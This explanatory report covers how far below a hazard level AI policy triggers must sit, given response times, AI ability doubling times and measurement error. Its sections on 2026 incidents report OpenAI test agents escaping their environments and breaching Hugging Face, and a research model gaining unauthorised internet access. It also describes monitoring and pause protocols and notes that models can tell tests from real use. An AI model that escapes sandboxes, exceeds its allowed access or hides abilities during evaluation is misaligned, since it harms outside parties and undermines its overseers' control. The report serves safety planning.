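# Setting AI policy triggers early enough to leave time to respond

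## What is a policy trigger, and how can it fire too late?

A policy trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that sets off a planned response when it occurs. Planners use triggers for dangers they can recognise as they approach but can't predict the date of. For example, a water authority might decide today to start work on a higher dyke once the sea has risen by a given amount, and an AI company might decide today to tighten its security once a model passes a given test. Much of the appeal of such a rule is that people can agree on it even if they disagree about how soon the danger will come. But the response takes time, and the danger keeps approaching while the work is under way.

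Suppose an AI company fears that its models will become good enough at hacking to bring down a power grid. Its staff judge that serious harm becomes possible once a model can do hacking jobs that take a skilled person 16 hours, so the company promises to act when a model can do eight-hour jobs. At that point it will rebuild its security so that nobody can steal the model, and restrict who may use the model's hacking skills. A model passes the eight-hour test on 1 March. Work starts that day and takes nine months, ending on 1 December. But the length of the jobs that the company's models can do has been doubling every four months, so it reaches 16 hours on 1 July. Although the company followed its rule, it has a dangerous model without the planned protections for five months.

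The 16-hour mark in this example is the hazard level, the level of ability at which serious harm becomes possible unless safeguards are in place. The distance between eight hours and 16 is the safety buffer. The four months from March to July are the lead time, which runs from the crossing of the trigger until ability reaches the hazard level. The nine months are the response time, which runs from the same crossing until the planned measures work. A trigger is early enough if

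lead time ≥ response time,

and four months is less than nine. At the same rate of growth, the company would have needed to set its trigger at a little over three hours. The length of job that its models can manage, which the staff follow from month to month, is a signpost: a quantity that people watch over time to tell whether a trigger is near.

Both clocks start when a model crosses the trigger, even if nobody has noticed. If the company tests its models only twice a year, the wait for the next test counts towards the response time. Flood planners do the same calculation in reverse. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) start from the point at which existing defences stop being good enough and subtract the time needed to study, prepare and build the next ones. The result is the last moment at which a government can decide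 and still be safe. (They call the subtracted period "lead time", which is nearly the opposite of what the term means here.) The period depends on the site as well as the measure, since builders may have to clear away older works first.

The hacking example is a miss, in which a hazard arrives when no trigger has fired or when one fired too late to allow a response. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the trigger fires but the hazard does not follow within the period the trigger was meant to cover. If the models had stayed at ten hours for some years, the company would have spent nine months and a lot of money on a danger that did not come. Lowering the trigger from eight hours to three makes a miss less likely but a false alarm more likely, and no placement removes both risks while growth remains uncertain.

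### Four kinds of trigger

A level trigger fires when a measured ability reaches a set value. AI companies' own safety rules mostly rely on this kind. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines a "capability threshold" as an ability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk if nobody has taken measures against it. One example is the ability to provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Read literally, this definition puts the trigger at the hazard level, with no buffer or lead time. The rule then protects people only if safeguards are ready before a model crosses the threshold, so the developer needs an earlier warning to start preparing them. The brief partly acknowledges this, noting that biological, chemical and cyber risks may need "significant resources and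 lead-time".

A precursor trigger is tied to a weaker ability that planners expect to appear before the dangerous one. A developer worried about the pathogen might start work on safeguards when a model can reliably find the mistakes in a written laboratory procedure, expecting models to manage this long before they can coach a beginner through the whole job. The trigger is unreliable if that expectation is wrong. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a broader precursor in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study that language models mostly drafted and human researchers directed and checked. They regard how much AI systems speed up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in ability. They argue that if AI systems automated more than half of that research, planners who count on a long wait for advanced AI would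 have to revise their assumptions.

A rate trigger fires when AI abilities grow faster than a set speed, whatever level they have reached. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so a model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. A company could, for instance, promise to bring its next safety review forward whenever the doubling time drops below three months.

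An input trigger depends on what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. The chief input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes an input trigger in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Since a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use, an input trigger can fire before there is a model to test.

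Raw compute doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms, so effective compute adjusts for them. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute in the biggest models grows about five times a year and that better algorithms add a further factor of about three, though it could be anywhere from two to six. Together, these make effective compute grow about fifteen times a year, with a range of ten to thirty. A trigger set at a fixed number of raw FLOP will therefore miss increasingly capable models. The Frontier Model Forum regards compute thresholds as at best a first filter, partly for this reason and partly because they also catch large models that can do no harm.

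It may seem odd to watch anything other than the danger itself. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, explain why planners often have to, with a hypothetical flood-protection scheme on the Niger River. They score a signpost by

informativeness = relevance × observability,

where relevance is how well a quantity tracks the thing that planners worry about, and observability is how well the data pin that quantity down. The flood that comes once in a hundred years is the most relevant thing to watch and a hopeless signpost, because a record long enough to show a change in it would show the change too late. The once-in-ten-years flood is less relevant, but 30 years of river records give a usable estimate of it. Training compute is at that end of the scale, easy to count and loosely tied to harm. A realistic trial of whether a model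 can help a beginner make a weapon is far more relevant, and much harder to run often or to read with confidence.

### Where the idea comes from

The signpost came out of military planning at the end of the Cold War. The US Army was trying to plan 25 to 30 years ahead just as the Soviet Union collapsed, and forecasts that extended existing trends had lost most of their value. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND study for the Army, proposed starting from the assumptions beneath a plan. Planners list the important assumptions, work out which could fail within the planning period, and choose signposts that would show one failing. Then they decide what to do now, both to keep the assumption true and to prepare for its failure. Dewar and colleagues said a signpost had to be genuine, meaning not planted by an opponent, and unambiguous, which they thought was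 the harder requirement.

An example from Dewar and colleagues shows how early a good signpost can appear. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended on an informal European agreement to keep the Soviet share of the market under 35%. Shell's planners thought the agreement would not survive a thaw between the Soviet Union and the West, so they listed people who might lead one. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist whom he brought to Moscow in 1985 as his chief adviser. When Dewar and colleagues wrote eight years later, the limit was only beginning to look likely to fall. They also give a more regular example from weapons development. The intervals between demonstrating a new technology and fielding it are fairly well known, so a demonstration indicates roughly when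 the technology will be in use.

Over the following decade, planners began to use triggers alongside signposts. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) paired monitoring with triggers for contingency plans. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) then argued more generally that when no single fixed policy does well in every plausible future, governments should build later adjustments into the policy from the start. Raso and colleagues credit that paper with the current meaning of "trigger", a critical value of a signpost beyond which planners carry out actions they specified in advance. Climate planners have since added an early warning before the trigger. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, this warning is called a signal, and the trigger that follows starts the change of course before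 the flooding becomes harmful.

In AI, this kind of trigger is called an "if-then commitment". If a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the developer will apply specified safeguards, or hold the model back until it can. The practice took hold in 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Developers jointly announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Flood planners set a trigger by working backward from the time a response takes, but AI policy has not always adopted this step. The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts thresholds by what they measure and does not cover how far ahead of the danger to set them.

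### Why AI strains the idea

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on AI may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. A trigger could offer a way out by letting governments decide now and act later, but only if the evidence arrives early enough for them to respond.

It is unusually hard to estimate how much time that will be. Working with the OECD, Bengio and colleagues describe four courses they consider plausible for AI up to 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 will quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but will remain unreliable and need a lot of human support. If progress slows, they will be useful assistants that can correct their own errors over longer tasks but still struggle to learn new skills. If progress continues, they will complete many professional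 tasks that take a person a month, with only high-level directions from people. If progress accelerates, they will match or surpass humans at cognitive work and learn as they go. The experts disagree about which course is most likely.

If a trigger is set one doubling of the time horizon below the hazard level, progress may stall just above the trigger and make it a false alarm. If progress continues, the lead time is one doubling time. Bengio and colleagues used about seven months, the average over the six years to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, the research group behind the measurement, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would cut the lead time to about three months. It would be shorter still if AI systems start to speed up AI research. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the next few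 years would compress six years of progress into two. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Even the lower probability is hard to ignore when a late trigger could be catastrophic.

AI abilities can also improve suddenly. Models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, when a planner following the trend would have expected gradual improvement. A buffer between the trigger and the hazard level helps only if models take time to cross it, and a sudden improvement can put a model past both between one test and the next. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these improvements are. Dewar and colleagues' worry about planted signposts also applies to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

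Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying thresholds in advance and to disputes over what crossing one means. This history seems weaker evidence than they take it to be, because governments had not committed beforehand to respond to those milestones. They do want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. The planned response is a review, which officials can start quickly and which commits them to little.

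Laws are among the slowest responses. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacentre. He sells the technology and his forecast is at the fast end of the range, but lawmaking would lag even under a slower one. On an older, slower estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate it would double about five times during three years of lawmaking, from one hour to most of a working week.

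## How long does it take to respond after a trigger fires?

The nine months in the hacking example were an assumption. Real responses to dangerous AI models have taken from a few weeks to well over a year, and the strongest protection against theft would take several years to build. The response time can be split into four delays. Noticing lasts from when a model crosses the trigger until somebody sees a sign of it, such as a test result or an incident. Verifying means making sure the sign is real. Deciding lasts until the people in charge authorise the response. Putting measures in place covers the engineering, hiring, building or lawmaking, and ends only when the measures work.

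If each step waits for the one before it, the delays add up:

response time = noticing + verifying + deciding + putting in place.

But a company doesn't have to wait for certainty. It can start building safeguards on a suspicion and keep testing while the engineers work, so that verifying and putting measures in place run side by side. Noticing still has to come first, and somebody still has to approve the spending. The response time is then

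response time = noticing + deciding + the longer of verifying and putting in place.

The drawback is that the company pays for a false alarm if the tests then show the model to be harmless.

### Noticing

This delay consists of the wait for the next test and the time people take to recognise a warning they already have. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI announced that the agents were its own on 21 July, ten days after the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

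The full delay was longer. OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, revealed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI took weeks to notice the problem, counted from the first of those signs. A trigger might have shortened the delay, because staff who have agreed beforehand to stop testing after one escape have less room to explain an escape away.

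OpenAI has since tried to cut this delay to minutes. Until July it focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. Under the new system, which the company describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should pause the work. Noticing, verifying and deciding would take about an hour in total. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. These time limits are targets, and they apply to suspicious behaviour, which monitors can catch as it happens, whereas a new ability may give no such sign until somebody tests for it.

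### Verifying and deciding

In early August, OpenAI also had to respond to a trigger based on a model's abilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. At this level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The usual option of delaying release until the safeguards are ready is not enough, because the model can do harm or be stolen while it is still inside the company.

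After a few days of testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day it published the finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The decision therefore took about a day, which is fast for a company whose rules have an advisory group recommend safeguards, executives approve or reject them, and a board committee oversee the result. It probably helped that OpenAI was already tightening its security because of Hugging Face.

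Verifying took much longer. On 1 September, 25 days after the first finding, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the work done in that time. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. So the company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and had experts try the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Outside reviews can take even longer. METR's review connected with Anthropic's speed threshold took 11 weeks.

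The wait for confirmation hardly delayed the safeguards, because OpenAI had started on them when it could not rule out the danger. Agence France-Presse reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that selected customers began to get the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. If OpenAI had waited until 1 September to start and the work had still taken 27 days, the rollout would have begun on 28 September.

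Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Uncertainty is therefore enough to start the work, so a slow test adds expense but doesn't reduce safety. The rule doesn't help if a developer treats an inconclusive test as a pass.

### Putting measures in place

Stopping work takes less time than making it safe to restart. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra projects that had not yet moved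 to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August, 38 days after OpenAI named its own models as the attackers and nearly seven weeks after the attack. Some smaller experiments were still waiting then. A training delay at Anthropic lasted about as long, at six weeks.

A pause in training also gives a company more time to respond, since its models don't become more dangerous in the meantime. But competitors' models can still become more dangerous, so a pause by one developer does little about a hazard that any of several developers could cause.

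OpenAI's dates show when it judged its measures good enough, which may not be when they worked. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) puts the restart at 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them do it. The second pause may have been shorter because OpenAI had already done so much hardening. But the need for a second pause suggests that the seven weeks before the August restart were too few. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, separately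 found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. It seems best to read all these figures as minimums.

The 27 days for Astra are also a minimum, because in August OpenAI was improving a system that already existed. It had been strengthening its protections against cyber misuse with each launch since February. It also reduced the work by initially giving only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Even then, the protection was partial. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

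Anthropic took about 20 months to go from promising its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to first using them, building more or less from nothing. These safeguards protect against the theft of a model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic made the promise in its original scaling policy, which the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates to 19 September 2023, and put the safeguards into effect in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. By then it had more than 100 security controls, along with automatic filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

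Twenty months overstates how long the work took, because for much of that time no model was close to needing the safeguards. Counting from the release of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to the May launch of Claude Opus 4 gives about three months. Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but Anthropic acknowledged at the time that models in the near future might, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a decision to start putting the standard in place for them. Three months is probably too short, since some of the preparation must have come earlier, so the true figure is somewhere between the two. Anthropic also activated the safeguards before it had determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, so the case doesn't show that a trigger would have fired in time.

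### Protecting a model from theft

The slowest measures are those that prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the weights back, so protection has to be in place before a theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, Level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic aims ASL-3 at sophisticated non-state attackers, which puts it closest to Level 3.

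Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. Parts of the technology did not exist, and some of the work, including rethinking how companies build data centres, might take years. SecurityWeek interpreted the study as suggesting that the necessary measures would take five years. Nevo later wrote on his own account, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that the United States was still "years away" from protecting AI against hostile states, and proposed a government effort lasting two to three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, has a target of 2028 or 2029, two to four years after publication. All of these timelines are forecasts, because nobody has built such a system.

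The forecasts also depend on what Level 5 requires, and the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about that. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers, in which case no response time is long enough. The forecasts depend on where companies start, too. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most leading developers were just finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3.

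Nevo and colleagues generally advise finishing one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But if a developer needs several levels within a few years, they recommend starting the slowest measures from the higher levels at once. That is sensible, and it suggests that an ability trigger is the wrong way to decide when to start those measures. In the hacking example, ability doubled every four months, so it would double nine times during a three-year building programme. A trigger set nine doublings below the hazard level would have fired when models could do jobs of about two minutes.

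Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply only in December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a company tests its models every three months and has promised a new set of safeguards on the scale of ASL-3. The response could take as little as three months if a test catches a model crossing the threshold at once, executives agree the same day, and building overlaps with verifying. It would take more than two years if the model crosses the threshold just after a test and each step waits for the one before. The next test would come three months later, followed by an 11-week outside review, a month of debate among executives (an assumption, since companies rarely publish such things), and 20 months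 of building.

Averaging these two cases would mislead a planner, because a trigger with 15 months of lead time would be comfortably early in the first and about a year late in the second. The delays are also likely to lengthen together, because emergencies draw on the same people. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI was repairing its research systems after Hugging Face while it prepared safeguards for Astra. A cautious planner should therefore compare the lead time with the slow end of the range, and use the fast end only for steps the company has rehearsed.

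| Type of response | Delay | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff and pause a suspicious run | About 1 hour | Estimate: a target set by OpenAI |
| Approve first precautions after a worrying test | About 1 day | Measured: Astra |
| Trace an attack to its source and announce it | 10 days | Measured: Hugging Face |
| Confirm a dangerous ability | 25 days inside a company; 11 weeks for an outside review | Measured: Astra; METR |
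| Pause training, repair the systems and restart | 11 to 38 days | Measured: OpenAI's two 2026 pauses; a minimum |
| Strengthen existing safeguards before a release | 27 days | Measured: Astra; leaves out work since February |
| Build a new set of safeguards | 3 to 20 months | Estimate from the dates of Anthropic's ASL-3 |
| Protect weights from the most capable states | 2 to 5 years | Estimate: nobody has done it |
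| Pass a law and bring its duties into force | More than 6½ years | Measured from the EU AI Act's proposal to a scheduled date |

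## How far below the danger level should a trigger sit?

The distance depends on how many times ability will double while the response is under way. Call the hazard level H, the trigger T, the response time L and the doubling time d. If growth is steady, ability reaches T × 2^(t/d) at a time t after a model crosses the trigger. It therefore reaches H after d × log₂(H/T), which is the lead time. For the lead time to be at least L, the trigger must satisfy

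T ≤ H × 2^(−L/d).

L/d, the response time divided by the doubling time, is the number of doublings that happen during the response. Each doubling halves the highest safe trigger. The response in the power-grid example allowed time for two and a quarter doublings, so its trigger belonged at about 3.4 hours. The ratio between the trigger and the hazard level is what matters. A company that promises only to act "well below" the hazard level is making an unstated assumption about growth.

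For a larger example, suppose serious harm becomes possible at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the response takes six months. The 160-hour figure is illustrative, since nobody has shown that a particular hazard begins there.

| Doubling time | Models it describes | Doublings in six months | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Released since 2024 | 2.05 | 39 hours |
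| 4 months | Recent models, as a round figure | 1.5 | 57 hours |
| 196 days | Released since 2019 | 0.93 | 84 hours |

### Where the doubling times come from

All three rest on METR's measurements. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) ran AI models on 170 software engineering and research tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating success rate to task length and found its time horizon, the length at which the curve passes 50%. Plotted against release dates, these horizons followed a steady exponential trend. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

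The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts, and METR's estimate from a 2023 start is 131 days. The choice of tasks matters less, though the older set gave 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a figure of four months from MIT Technology Review, close to METR's 131 days.

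Some of the recent growth in AI time horizons may come from how they are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the time they take people. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The models of 2024 started near the bottom of that easy range, which may have made progress since then look faster than it was. Fithian's result also means that a very wide buffer gives less warning than its size suggests. A trigger at two minutes is nine doublings below a 16-hour hazard, but models could cross the first four quickly.

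### Can anyone read a trigger at 39 hours?

In May 2026 nobody could reliably measure whether a model had reached a trigger set at 39, 57 or 84 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, has warned since then that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30.

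An early version of Claude Mythos Preview prompted the warning. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The model might therefore already have crossed a 39-hour trigger, so a company relying on that trigger would not have known whether to act.

METR has since built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results, and Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones. That should make it easier to tell whether a model has reached a trigger set in the tens of hours. But the human times for these tasks are estimates, and in March METR (2026) found that only about 80% of its estimates for earlier tasks were within a factor of four of the true time.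 A fourfold error could move a measurement from well below the trigger to well above it.

The new tasks also make it less clear which horizon a trigger should use. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful. For a hazard such as hacking, where an attack plainly works or fails, the horizon on checkable tasks seems the right measure. For automated research, that measure could set off a false alarm, because a model might handle month-long programming jobs long before it could choose what to study.

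### Correcting for the wait between tests

So far the six months have covered only deciding on the safeguards and building them. A company that tests at intervals of c should also allow for the longest possible wait before a test, which is c, so the rule becomes

T ≤ H × 2^(−(L + c)/d).

With tests every three months and a doubling time of 89 days, the trigger falls from 39 hours to 19. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, calls for new tests at least every six months, or sooner if effective compute has quadrupled. At the 89-day rate, a six-month wait would lower the trigger by a factor of four. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, which lowers the trigger by another 5–10%. A company can't leave the testing to METR, which has limited staff and skips some releases.

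### Correcting for measurement error

The buffer needs to cover only readings that are too low, because those delay the response, while readings that are too high set it off early. METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the true figure could be 2.3 times the estimate. Dividing the 19-hour trigger by 2.3 lowers it to about eight hours.

This margin may be larger than necessary for recent models, because several problems inflate their estimated time horizons. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven when METR excluded the tasks it had published. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Under the standard fit, failures on easy tasks also raise the estimate, because they flatten the curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task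 shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine.

Other errors are more dangerous because they make a model's time horizon look too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that several people failed looks shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted the failures too, and horizons rose by 28–47%. Weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model to show its full ability in a test, also makes readings too low. When METR moved its tests to new software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from about nine minutes to six, and METR thinks the old setup probably drew out slightly more of its ability.

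An error that affects every reading equally does less damage. If METR's time horizons are all too high by a factor of two, the trigger and the hazard level are both off by that factor, provided somebody measured the hazard level on the same tasks. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. Errors do more damage when experts set the hazard level from their knowledge of real attacks and the company measures its trigger with a test suite, because errors in the suite then become errors in the buffer.

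### Why the fast end of the range governs

A planner unsure how fast AI ability will grow might choose the middle estimate of the doubling time, four months, and set the trigger at 57 hours. If the doubling time turns out to be 89 days, models reach the danger level of 160 hours after about 19 weeks, and the safeguards arrive seven weeks late. If it is 196 days, the safeguards are ready three and a half months early. The second error is larger in days but far less serious, because it means paying for safeguards sooner than necessary, while the first leaves a dangerous model unprotected.

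A trigger at 39 hours is early enough at all three rates. At the slowest, it fires 13 months before the hazard, seven months earlier than necessary. How much extra warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. The fastest rate considered should also be one that somebody has good reason to expect, because a planner who allows for every conceivable rate will set a trigger that has already fired.

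There are decent arguments that 89 days is too fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, attributes much of the recent pace to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. Its best guess is that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute and companies can no longer multiply it cheaply. One commenter pointed out that the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its earlier slope. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-style forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

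Naam's evidence is a good reason to set H with care, because a model with a 160-hour horizon on tidy tests may be far from able to do a month's work for a real employer. It is a weaker reason to relax d, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model. The company has to finish its safeguards before anyone puts the model to its most capable use, which may be very different from an average office job.

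### Growth that itself speeds up

The rule assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last, but there is now some evidence against this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the central estimate that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, and these are scores on a general index, so nobody can put the 1.9 directly into a formula about time horizons.

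If growth doubles in speed on the day the trigger fires, the lead time halves. Planners should therefore set d in the rule to the doubling time they expect during the response, which may be shorter than any they have measured. A smaller d is enough if growth speeds up only once, but if it keeps speeding up, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The first two then take 156 days instead of 178, part of a third fits into the six months, and the trigger drops from 39 hours to about 28.

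The rule fails if growth accelerates faster. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the series runs 89, 44.5, 22 days and so on, and its sum never exceeds 178 days. Ability would reach any level in less than the six months that the response takes. Limits on experiments and chips would soon slow this growth, but four such doublings, a sixteenfold gain, would take only 167 days. A company that sees this pattern beginning can't fix its plan by lowering a trigger that its models have yet to cross. It would have to start the response at once or slow its own development.

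It may take several models to tell a one-off step from continued acceleration. Thezvi notes that the public models alone fit a one-off step at Claude Mythos, but adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes continued acceleration look more likely.

### Jumps between releases

Ability can also jump from one model to the next. METR's estimate grew by a factor of about 2.2, from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to just under 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR logged the two results nine weeks apart, and an 89-day doubling time predicts growth by a factor of about 1.6 over that period, so the jump was roughly 1.4 times the trend. Only this excess needs a separate margin, because the check interval already allows for growth on trend. Part of the jump may be noise. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from a handful of published tasks about optimising AI programs, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than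 its predecessor.

Applying these corrections in turn to the 160-hour hazard, with a six-month response and an 89-day doubling time, gives:

| Correction | Divide by | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39 hours |
| Three months between tests | 2.0 | 19 hours |
| Reading may be too low | 2.3 | 8 hours |
| Jump above trend | 1.4 | 6 hours |

Six hours is probably too cautious, because it allows for a very low reading and an unusually large jump at the same time. If the two errors are independent, a planner can express them in doublings and combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. This lowers the divisor for both from 3.2 to about 2.5 and raises the trigger to nearly eight hours. The corrections therefore bring a trigger that was too high to measure well inside the range METR could measure in 2026.

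METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 had already passed this trigger by February 2026. On the 89-day trend, models would take about 11 months to get from 12 hours to 160, so a company that began its six-month response at 12 hours would have five months to spare if none of the errors occurred. Responding this early is a heavy burden for an assumed hazard, and most of that burden comes from poor measurement and fast growth. Better tests would let the company wait longer without taking more risk.

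### How flood planners set the distance

Climate adaptation already has tested terms for the same problem. In 2013 Haasnoot and colleagues proposed dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in which planners map several sequences of measures and switch between them as conditions change. Their equivalent of the hazard level is the adaptation threshold, and planners count back from it to find the latest they can safely decide. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise*, by Stephens, Bell and Lawrence, added a way to estimate when each warning will come and how likely it is to come too late.

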